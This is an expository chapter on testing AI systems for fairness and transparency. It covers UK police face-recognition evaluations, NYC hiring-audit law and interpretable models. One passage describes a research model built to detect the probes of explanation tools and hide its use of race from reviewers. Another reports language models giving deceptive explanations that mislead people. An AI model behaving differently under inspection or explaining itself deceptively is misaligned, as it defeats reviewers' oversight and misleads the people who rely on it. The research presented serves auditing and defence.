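Checking more metrics will not settle whether a system is fair. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that if two groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of metrics a system satisfies, there is another it violates, even when the base rates are equal. The result is less serious than it sounds, because the proof counts every measurable difference between the groups as a violation of some metric, and many such differences will matter to nobody. It is still a good reason for test reports to name the metrics a system passed rather than declare the system fair.

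Somebody must then decide whose complaint matters most. Kaas and colleagues found no widely agreed procedure for choosing a metric. Whoever chooses the metric should do so before the test, just as a trial's stopping criteria are set before it starts.

### A test of police face searches

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, they can search for the face in the Police National Database. The software compares the picture with stored images, mostly of people whom police have arrested, and returns a list of candidates for trained staff to examine. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), written for the Home Office, reports a test of this software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the tested version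 dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had since updated it several times, so the results describe the version police were using rather than the company's current product.

The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from 2022, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The reference database held about 180,000 custody images from the Metropolitan Police, split equally between men and women of these three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, so the software should have found it. In 3,914 searches, it contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any match above the threshold was false.

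With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. However, without a threshold it also returns candidates for everyone who isn't in the database. Setting a threshold produced the following rates.

| Threshold | Correct matches: Asian | Black | White | False positives: Asian | Black | White | Black women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
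| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found nearly everyone it should have, at roughly equal rates across groups, but the people it falsely matched were almost all Asian or Black. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false positives but introduced a disparity in misses. The software missed 13% of the Black volunteers it should have found, compared with 9% of the white and 2% of the Asian volunteers. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise on these photographs, although it produced too few false positives for the laboratory to establish a difference between groups.

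A test that divided people only by sex or only by ethnicity would not have shown the rate for Black women. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 3.8% for all women, 5.5% for all Black people and 0.4% for Black men.

The 0.04% error rate for white volunteers had a standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance, that was also 0.04%, because every error came from a single person. The software was clearly much worse for Black people, since chance would produce a gap like this less than one time in 1,000, but the white volunteers' rate is too imprecise to support a claim that it was 137 times worse.

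The test also can't establish the false discovery rate, the share of matches that are wrong, which is what a detective looking at a match most needs to know. That rate depends on how many of the people in police pictures are in the database. If half of them were, about 9% of the matches for Black women would be wrong at 0.8. If only one in ten were, about 47% would be wrong, compared with about 1% for white women.

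### Who bears a false match

The ethnic groups in the table above are those of the people in the search pictures. But when the software matches an unknown suspect's picture to the wrong person in the database, that innocent person is the one at risk, because they may become a suspect.

The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top candidate in searches that should have found nobody. At a threshold of 0.7, with search pictures spread evenly across the six groups of men and women, 37% of these false candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. After the laboratory reweighted the pictures to match arrest figures, 29% of the false candidates were white men, who made up 69% of the arrests, and 9% were Black women, who made up 1% of the arrests.

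The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search pictures can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm. Both effects appear in its figures. Changing the mix cut Black women's share of the false candidates from 37% to 9%, but 9% is still about nine times their share of the arrests. Black women would probably make up a much smaller share of a real police database than the one-sixth in the test, which should make a false match with one of them less likely, but the laboratory did not test this.

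### Testing the definition of "equitable"

The laboratory counted a system as equitable if performance did not vary between groups, if the variation was not statistically significant, or if the variation made no meaningful difference to the people affected. All three criteria are open to objection, and the Cognitec report does not use any of them to reach an overall verdict.

At 0.9, there were no false positives, but correct matches varied significantly. The laboratory treats a missed match as having little effect on the person in the picture, which makes sense for a suspect. But police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a later test, and a missing person's family would want the match.

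If a fairness test accepts any gap between groups that is not statistically significant, a system is more likely to pass when fewer people are tested. A gap is significant, at the usual 5% level, if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With few enough people, no gap can be significant. If a hiring system rejects half of all applicants and all four from a small minority, chance would do the same one time in 16, or about 6%. Rejecting every minority applicant could be significant only if there were at least five of them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of any size.

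*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured the problem by planting the same artificial gap in groups of different sizes. The method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of medical risk models for 16 diseases, had the same limit as the chest X-ray comparison. It found an average error gap of 0.113 between age groups, and the gap was not significant for any disease, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.329 or larger.

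A better report would give the size of each gap, the range of values consistent with the data, the number of people in each group and the smallest gap the test could have detected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting the result as "unresolved" if the test could not have found a gap large enough to matter. The organisation can then test more people, combine groups, or adopt a safeguard that does not depend on statistical significance.

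The requirement that variation be inconsequential comes closest to an ethical judgment, and a measurement laboratory is badly placed to make it. Whether variation is inconsequential depends on what police do after a false match, including how carefully staff check the candidates, and the laboratory excluded that checking from its test. Before the test, a panel that includes people likely to appear in the database could define "inconsequential" as a maximum false match rate for the worst-affected group.

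### What zero errors can prove

At the 0.9 threshold, the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches. If its true false positive rate were *r* and the searches were independent, the chance of seeing no false matches would be (1 − *r*) to the power of 3,914. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.08%, so the test rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about one in 1,300. Dividing three by the number of error-free searches gives nearly the same answer.

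That limit applies to the volunteers as a whole. Sixty of them were Black women, the group with the most reason to want a guarantee. If everyone supplied a similar number of pictures, these women would have accounted for about 590 of the searches. Their limit would then be three divided by 590, or about 0.5%, which is more than six times as high as the limit for all volunteers.

It is weaker still because the searches were not independent. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs. If a woman looks like somebody in the database, several of her photographs will probably produce the same false match, so ten photographs of one woman provide much less information than one photograph each of ten women. At 0.8, the standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, when 590 independent searches would have given about 1.2. The searches therefore provided roughly as much information as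 130 independent ones. If the same were true at 0.9, the test could only rule out a false positive rate above about 2% for Black women.

The true rate is probably well below that, since the rate had already dropped to 1.2% at a threshold of 0.85 and falls as the threshold rises. This inference depends on the trend across thresholds, because the zero alone is weak evidence.

The result is also limited because the photographs were generally sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Security camera pictures are often worse, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that police may need a different threshold for them.

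### The Idemia and Corsight tests

In the same month, the laboratory reported on software from another company, Idemia, which the Home Office had chosen for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches. Here the scores separated completely. No false match scored above 3,051 and no true match scored below 3,981, so any threshold in between gave a perfect result for every group. (Each company has its own scale, so its thresholds mean nothing on another's.)

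This result is much better than Cognitec's, and it shows that the earlier disparities were avoidable in face recognition. The impossibility results do not apply to it because perfect prediction is one of their exceptions. It still has the limits of an error-free test on 401 people. Blurrier pictures could also close the gap that this test found between true and false scores.

At a deliberately low threshold of 2,010, differences reappeared, with a false positive rate of 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory compared all six groups of men and women together and found that chance would produce differences this large 6.8% of the time, so it did not count them as significant. Based on the laboratory's own standard errors, a direct comparison of Black and white women would have given a figure of about 2%, which is significant. But six groups make 15 possible pairs, and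 anyone who picks the most striking pair after seeing the results will find "significant" gaps too often. Testers can avoid this by naming the important comparisons in advance. After the Cognitec results, comparing Black women with white women would have been an obvious choice.

The Home Office said it would base the service's settings on this test and other evidence, and monitor its fairness in use.

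Passers-by are the people most at risk from a false match in live face recognition, which the Metropolitan Police uses in London. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers, who each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times. The laboratory searched for them in a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far longer than the lists police use, because a long list produces more false alerts to study. It then divided the false alert rates by 10 or 100 to estimate the rates for lists of 18,000 and 1,800.

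By then the laboratory had tightened its definition of fairness. It now required any statistically significant variation to be inconsequential, and judged this against a police guideline that false alerts should affect fewer than one person in 1,000. It also calculated a false alert rate for each volunteer and averaged the rates, so that ten walks by one person did not count as ten people.

At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was one in 375. The laboratory called the system not equitable because the variation between groups was significant and the rate broke the guideline. With a watchlist of 1,800, the estimate fell to one in 3,700, and the laboratory called the same system equitable. The verdict changed because there were fewer false alerts for everyone. That is a defensible reason, but it doesn't show that the system treated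 groups equally, since Black women were just as overrepresented among the false alerts as before.

At a threshold of 55 there were seven false alerts, from three volunteers. Judging by the group averages, one Black woman triggered five of them. The laboratory wrote that the number was "too low to reveal demographic variation", yet declared the system equitable at this setting because the variation was not significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was about one in 1,200, just inside the guideline, but the standard error was as large as the estimate. The true rate could easily be outside the guideline, so "unresolved" would have been a better verdict.

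The results for correct matches at 55 have a different weakness. Black men had the highest rate, 94%, and white men the lowest, 86%, but the difference was not significant. The rate also varied by day, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on one at Piccadilly Circus, and more Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day than on any other. Better conditions that day may have raised the rate for Black people. Spreading each group evenly across the days would have avoided this problem.

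| System and threshold | False positives: Asian | Black | White | The laboratory's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | None given |
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | None given |
| Idemia, 3,052 to 3,981 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Equitable |
| Idemia, 2,010 | 6.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% | None given |
| Corsight, 55 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% | Equitable with 18,000 or 1,800 faces |
| Corsight, 50 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0% | Not equitable with 18,000 faces; equitable with 1,800 |

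All the rates in the table are for about 180,000 reference faces. Corsight's rates come from video of moving people, so they don't show whether its software is better or worse than software that searches still photographs. The police summary of the Corsight test, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, mentions that the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50. It reports the favourable findings at 63 and 55 but omits the finding at 50.

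### When the output is text

A language model that summarises case notes gives no score and has no threshold, so testers have to decide what counts as an error before they can sort its summaries into true and false positives.

One way to measure a model's fairness is to change a single detail in its input and see whether its output changes. For example, a council might use a model to summarise notes about older people who need care. Testers would take 500 sets of notes, make a copy of each that differs only in the person's sex, and have the model summarise both versions. They would then remove names and pronouns from the summaries and ask readers to check whether each one leaves out a care need in the notes. An omitted need is a false negative, and an invented need is a false positive.

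Suppose that in 40 of the pairs, the model omits a need from only one version, the woman's in 28 pairs and the man's in 12. If sex made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 60. There are 16 more omissions for women in 500 pairs, a gap of about three percentage points. The council still has to judge how serious those omissions are, since leaving out a fall is worse than leaving out a preference for morning visits.

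This design avoids the conflict between metrics because the two versions contain the same needs and so have the same base rate. But it measures only the effect of the word "woman" or "man", and real notes about women and men differ in many other ways. If the model summarises notes about dementia badly, whichever sex has more dementia will fare worse, and the paired test will not detect this. The council would also need to check real notes, group by group.

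A fairness test can also miss a disparity that exists. Researchers have long tested employers with audit studies, sending out matched job applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues adjusted hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

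A language model can produce a different summary each time it reads the same notes, so testers should run each version several times to find out how much the summaries vary when nothing has changed. These repeats describe one case more precisely, but they can't replace more cases. If testers use a second language model to read thousands of summaries, they need to compare a sample of its judgments with those of human readers, separately for each group, because the second model may have its own biases.

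## Checking transparency

Outsiders can rely on the numbers from a fairness test only if they can find out how the testers got them. Transparency also matters to people who will never read a test report, such as a caseworker looking at a risk score or a claimant whose payments have stopped. A reviewer, a caseworker and a claimant need different information, so a review should check separately what each of them can find out.

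### Who needs to know what

| Audience | What to check | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, who must trace how a system was built | Records of the data, model version, threshold and design decisions | Pick past outputs at random and ask the team to reproduce them | The team can't say which version or data produced an output |
| The operator, who must judge an output | Whether staff can tell a good output from a bad one | Plant known errors among ordinary cases, with and without the explanation | Staff make no better decisions with the explanation than without it |
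| The person affected, who must know about the system and how to object | Whether the notice is easy to find and understand, and whether objections work | Ask ordinary people to find the notice, explain it and file a test objection | They can't find it, or the objection never reaches anyone who can change the decision |

The reviewer should choose which outputs to trace, because if the team chooses, it will pick well-documented ones. Reviewers also depend on people telling them about problems without being asked. British officials, for example, did not at first tell the data regulator about the bias in police facial recognition searches.

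The operator's test has to count both the wrong outputs that staff accept and the correct outputs they overrule. Suppose staff check 400 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. Without explanations, they catch 18 of the 40 errors and overrule 20 of the 360 correct outputs, so they make the right decision in 358 cases. With explanations, they catch 24 errors, which would look like a success if the team reported nothing else, but they also overrule 50 correct outputs, so the number of right decisions falls to 334.

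A system can be transparent to one audience but not another. If a welfare office publishes the source code of a system it uses, a reviewer can learn a great deal from it, but the code doesn't help a claimant who has never heard of the system.

### Documents for the reviewer

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed that whoever assembles a dataset fill in a data sheet, answering questions such as why they collected the data, whom the data describe, how they cleaned the data and who will maintain the dataset. For a chest X-ray model, the answers should show how many Black women the training images came from. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers describe a trained model in a model card, listing the uses they intended and those they advise against, and reporting results by group and by combinations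 of groups, such as women with darker skin.

Developers write these documents about their own work and often leave out the parts a reviewer most needs. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were least likely to complete those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

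A reviewer can see when a section is blank, but a completed section may still be wrong or out of date. The reviewer should therefore recompute at least one of its figures from the underlying data.

### The UK's public records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to tell the public about their algorithmic tools. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly. Each record has a short description in plain language, followed by details of who owns the tool, how it affects decisions, what staff do with its output, which data it uses and what risks the organisation has assessed.

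The UK government launched its algorithmic transparency standard in November 2021, and for a long time few organisations used it. In February 2024 ministers announced that central departments would have to publish records. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out that December which organisations and tools the requirement covered. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The other six date from the first two and a half years, when publication was voluntary.

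The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool within the rules that departments had identified by March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government met this target and that the total had reached 125 records. An undated count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives 136 records from 73 public bodies.

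This is a large improvement, but nobody outside government can say what share of tools the records cover. Departments measured their success against a list of tools they had compiled themselves. The target also left out the many public bodies attached to departments, and any tool that a department identified after March 2025. An independent reviewer could get a better estimate by comparing the register with government contracts and spending data, and asking about each AI purchase that has no record.

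Organisations may also withhold information. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* gives reasons including harm to law enforcement or commercial interests, and the risk that people would game the system. These can be good reasons, but policing and fraud detection are also areas where a mistaken flag can do serious harm, so a reviewer should see the full record even if the public can't.

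Other governments have had similar trouble. Australia made AI transparency statements compulsory for its agencies in February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many were hard to locate or contained little useful information, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). City & State (2026) reports that New York City still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use.

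### A model that people can read

Some models are simple enough for a reviewer to check how they reach every prediction. An explainable boosting machine is a model of this kind for tabular data, such as benefit records. Its prediction is a sum:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *y* is 1 if a claim contains an error and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the probability of an error, *p*. The starting value β₀ is the same for every claim. Each function *f*ᵢ turns one feature of the claim, such as the number of missed appointments, into a number of points, and the last sum adds points for selected pairs of features. The function *g* converts *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so can equal a sum of points.

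The software learns each *f*ᵢ by adding up many tiny decision trees that look only at that feature, and it works through the features in turn. The result is a curve or lookup table for each feature, which a reviewer can print out. Suppose a welfare office's model produces these points for one claimant:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 |
| Three changes of income in a year | +0.90 |
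| Two missed appointments | +0.70 |
| Household of four | −0.20 |
| Income changes and missed appointments together | +0.25 |
| Total | −0.55 |

The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.55), or about 37%. If the office investigates everyone above 30%, it will investigate this claimant.

Suppose the three recorded changes of income were a clerical error and there were none. If the table gives −0.10 points for no changes and the pair adds nothing, the total is −1.80 and the probability falls to 14%. The claimant can dispute a specific fact, and a caseworker with a calculator can confirm that correcting it would change the outcome. Amsterdam used a model of this kind in its welfare fraud trial, and published the model and an entry in the city's algorithm register.

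*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, shows how useful this can be to reviewers. They trained a model with the same additive structure to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Because the asthma term was readable, doctors could spot it and remove it.

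Readability has limits. If two features are closely related, such as income and rent, the model may divide the points between them almost arbitrarily, so neither curve means much alone. The points for a postcode also don't show whether it stands in for ethnicity, so a reviewer has to compare groups to find out. The method is unsuitable for reading X-rays or summarising case notes.

For those tasks, developers usually explain a complex model after the fact. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Another method, SHAP, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Both can produce a list of points that looks like the table above, but the list only describes the model's calculation and can be wrong, whereas the table is the calculation itself.

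An after-the-fact explanation can even be made wrong on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that judged real defendants in the COMPAS data by their race. When it detected the artificial cases that the explanation methods create, it switched to a rule based on a harmless feature, and the explanations then mostly pointed to that feature. Few organisations would go to this much trouble to deceive a reviewer, but the experiment is a good reason not to accept such an explanation as proof that a model ignores race. Comparing the model's decisions across racial groups on real cases would have exposed it.

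For tabular data, an organisation can train both a readable model and an opaque one and compare their accuracy. The readable model is often about as accurate, in which case there is little reason to choose the opaque one.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see how it weighted each one.

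People who saw a clear model with two features were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers attributed this to information overload, saying that participants who were busy with the numbers paid less attention to the odd apartment.

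These were members of the public guessing prices, and experts might do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). On their own, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which might for example tend to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the advice came with an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which could in principle have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by about 9 points. The small difference between the two falls could easily be chance.

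Language models make this problem harder because they explain themselves fluently whether they are right or wrong. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

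In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to judge whether news headlines were true. A wrong verdict from the AI misled people more when it came with a misleading explanation than when it came alone. Logically invalid explanations were less convincing.

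These experiments used different tasks, so they don't establish how much any particular explanation would help or hurt. But sources and contradictions both give people a way to check the answer. For the council that summarises case notes, this suggests linking each statement in a summary to the sentence it came from, so that a social worker can look it up. A paragraph in which the model justifies its summary would probably make staff more confident without making them more accurate. Links wouldn't reveal a care need that the summary had left out, so the council would still have to plant some omissions and count how many the staff found.

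### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, and it has three main requirements.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to use an automated tool to assess candidates only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The notice must let candidates request an alternative selection process, but employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500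 per violation per day.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires auditors to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and to divide each rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 200 of 400 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the selection rates are 50% and 42%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84. That is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

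If the tool gives scores, auditors instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the highest scorers. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women are selected at a third of the men's rate.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would do very well on it.

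### Who published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the law's effects a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. The search and replies from the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

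The study can't show whether the remaining 95% or so of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools at all, and others may have sent notices to applicants privately. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

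Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously good. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination under other laws. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation of Local Law 144 is about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

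*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is more compatible with the earlier one than it seems, because it is a share of audits and the earlier one is a share of ratios. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. With so many small groups, some low ratios will also occur by chance.

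Missing data weaken the audits more than either figure suggests. In 83% of them, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left those people out. The tool with the ratio of 0.84, for example, could have had another 20 applicants who didn't state their race. If all 20 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.70. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.03. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits that reported how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but that assumes all the missing people belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

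Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law lets auditors use artificial test data if there are too few real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. The law also lets employers pool their data, so the results an applicant reads may come from other companies' candidates. Reports from four companies using the same supplier's tools appeared to contain results from the same analyses. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

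The law did little for applicants, so it mostly failed the test for the person affected. Wright and colleagues' students often could not find the documents, even though they had been trained to look for them, and none of the reports explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### How the city enforced the law

The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few, as the department's commissioner told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025). The commissioner also described an approach that put education first. Applicants have to know about a tool to complain about it, so an employer that gives no notice is unlikely to face a complaint.

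In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A reviewer could run this kind of test on any complaints process in an afternoon.

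The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells such audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

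The 17 possible violations are unproven, and one company may account for several of them. The comparison is still good evidence about the department's checking, because both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies. It is much weaker evidence about employers in general, because the 32 companies came only from lists of employers that had published an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, and help from the city's technology office in reviewing audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its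 own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

Enforcement may have become tougher in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner who has a record of aggressive enforcement. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. So far, the evidence of change concerns the department's capacity and intentions, not penalties under Local Law 144.

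The law's requirements have stayed much the same. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not amend the audit rules. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes different approaches in other states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees about their use of AI, although the state has postponed the detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices that name the tool and the data it uses, but no bias audit. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have made employers give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, so rejected applicants in Connecticut will know which software assessed their application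 but may not learn what to dispute.

### Disclosure, appeals and trust

Governments often justify transparency by saying that it builds public trust. The UK's Government Digital Service reports in *Working in the open* that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the transparency records increase understanding and trust. A survey of benefit recipients suggests that the effect on trust may be small.

Mengchen Dong of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics and their colleagues surveyed more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), respondents chose between waiting, for instance, eight weeks for a human official to decide on a benefit claim and having AI decide sooner with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrongful rejection. Many would accept some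 loss of accuracy for a faster decision, but people receiving benefits were significantly more reluctant.

People who weren't receiving benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. A panel of professionals carrying out the pre-trial review may make the same mistake about the claimants it is meant to protect.

The researchers told some participants that they could appeal the AI's decision to a human official, which raised trust only slightly. The appeal was hypothetical, so the result doesn't show how people would feel after using one that worked. It also doesn't show that a right of appeal is useless, since the main purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes.

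Trust is a poor measure of transparency because it can rise for bad reasons. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A welfare office could gain trust by issuing a reassuring leaflet about a model that makes many mistakes. An honest notice that reveals a high error rate ought to reduce trust, so a reviewer who relied on a trust survey would wrongly count the notice as a failure.

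A better check is whether people can use the information. After a trial, a welfare office could report how many of the people it flagged knew about the model, how many objected, how long they waited and how many mistakes it corrected. In the earlier example, the office wrongly flagged 160 claimants. If 16 of them appealed and 12 won, the office could advertise that 75% of these appeals succeeded, but it would have left 148 of the 160 mistakes uncorrected. To find more of them, it would have to recheck a random sample of the people who never appealed.

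## Putting ethical claims and safety evidence into one argument

A hospital that wants to try an AI system may already have safety tests, error rates by group, an impact assessment and a draft notice for patients, but someone still has to explain why these justify a trial. An assurance case gives that explanation as a claim about the system, broken into smaller claims, each backed by evidence that others can challenge.

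Most assurance cases are safety cases, and ethical assurance developed partly from these engineering arguments. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform.

### The parts of an assurance case

Suppose the clinic that wants to screen for diabetic eye disease has to argue that its trial will be fair. Its case might have the parts below, and a critic could challenge any of them.

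| Part | The clinic's version | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The trial will be fair to patients | Patients and the clinic mean different things by "fair" |
| Context | Adults with diabetes, the clinic's current camera, a six-month trial | The supplier updates the model halfway through |
| Strategy | Show that missed disease is rare in every group and that everyone diagnosed can get treatment | This leaves out patients whose photographs the system can't read |
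| Smaller claim | The system misses at most 9% of true cases in any ethnic group | Patients might reasonably think 9% is too many |
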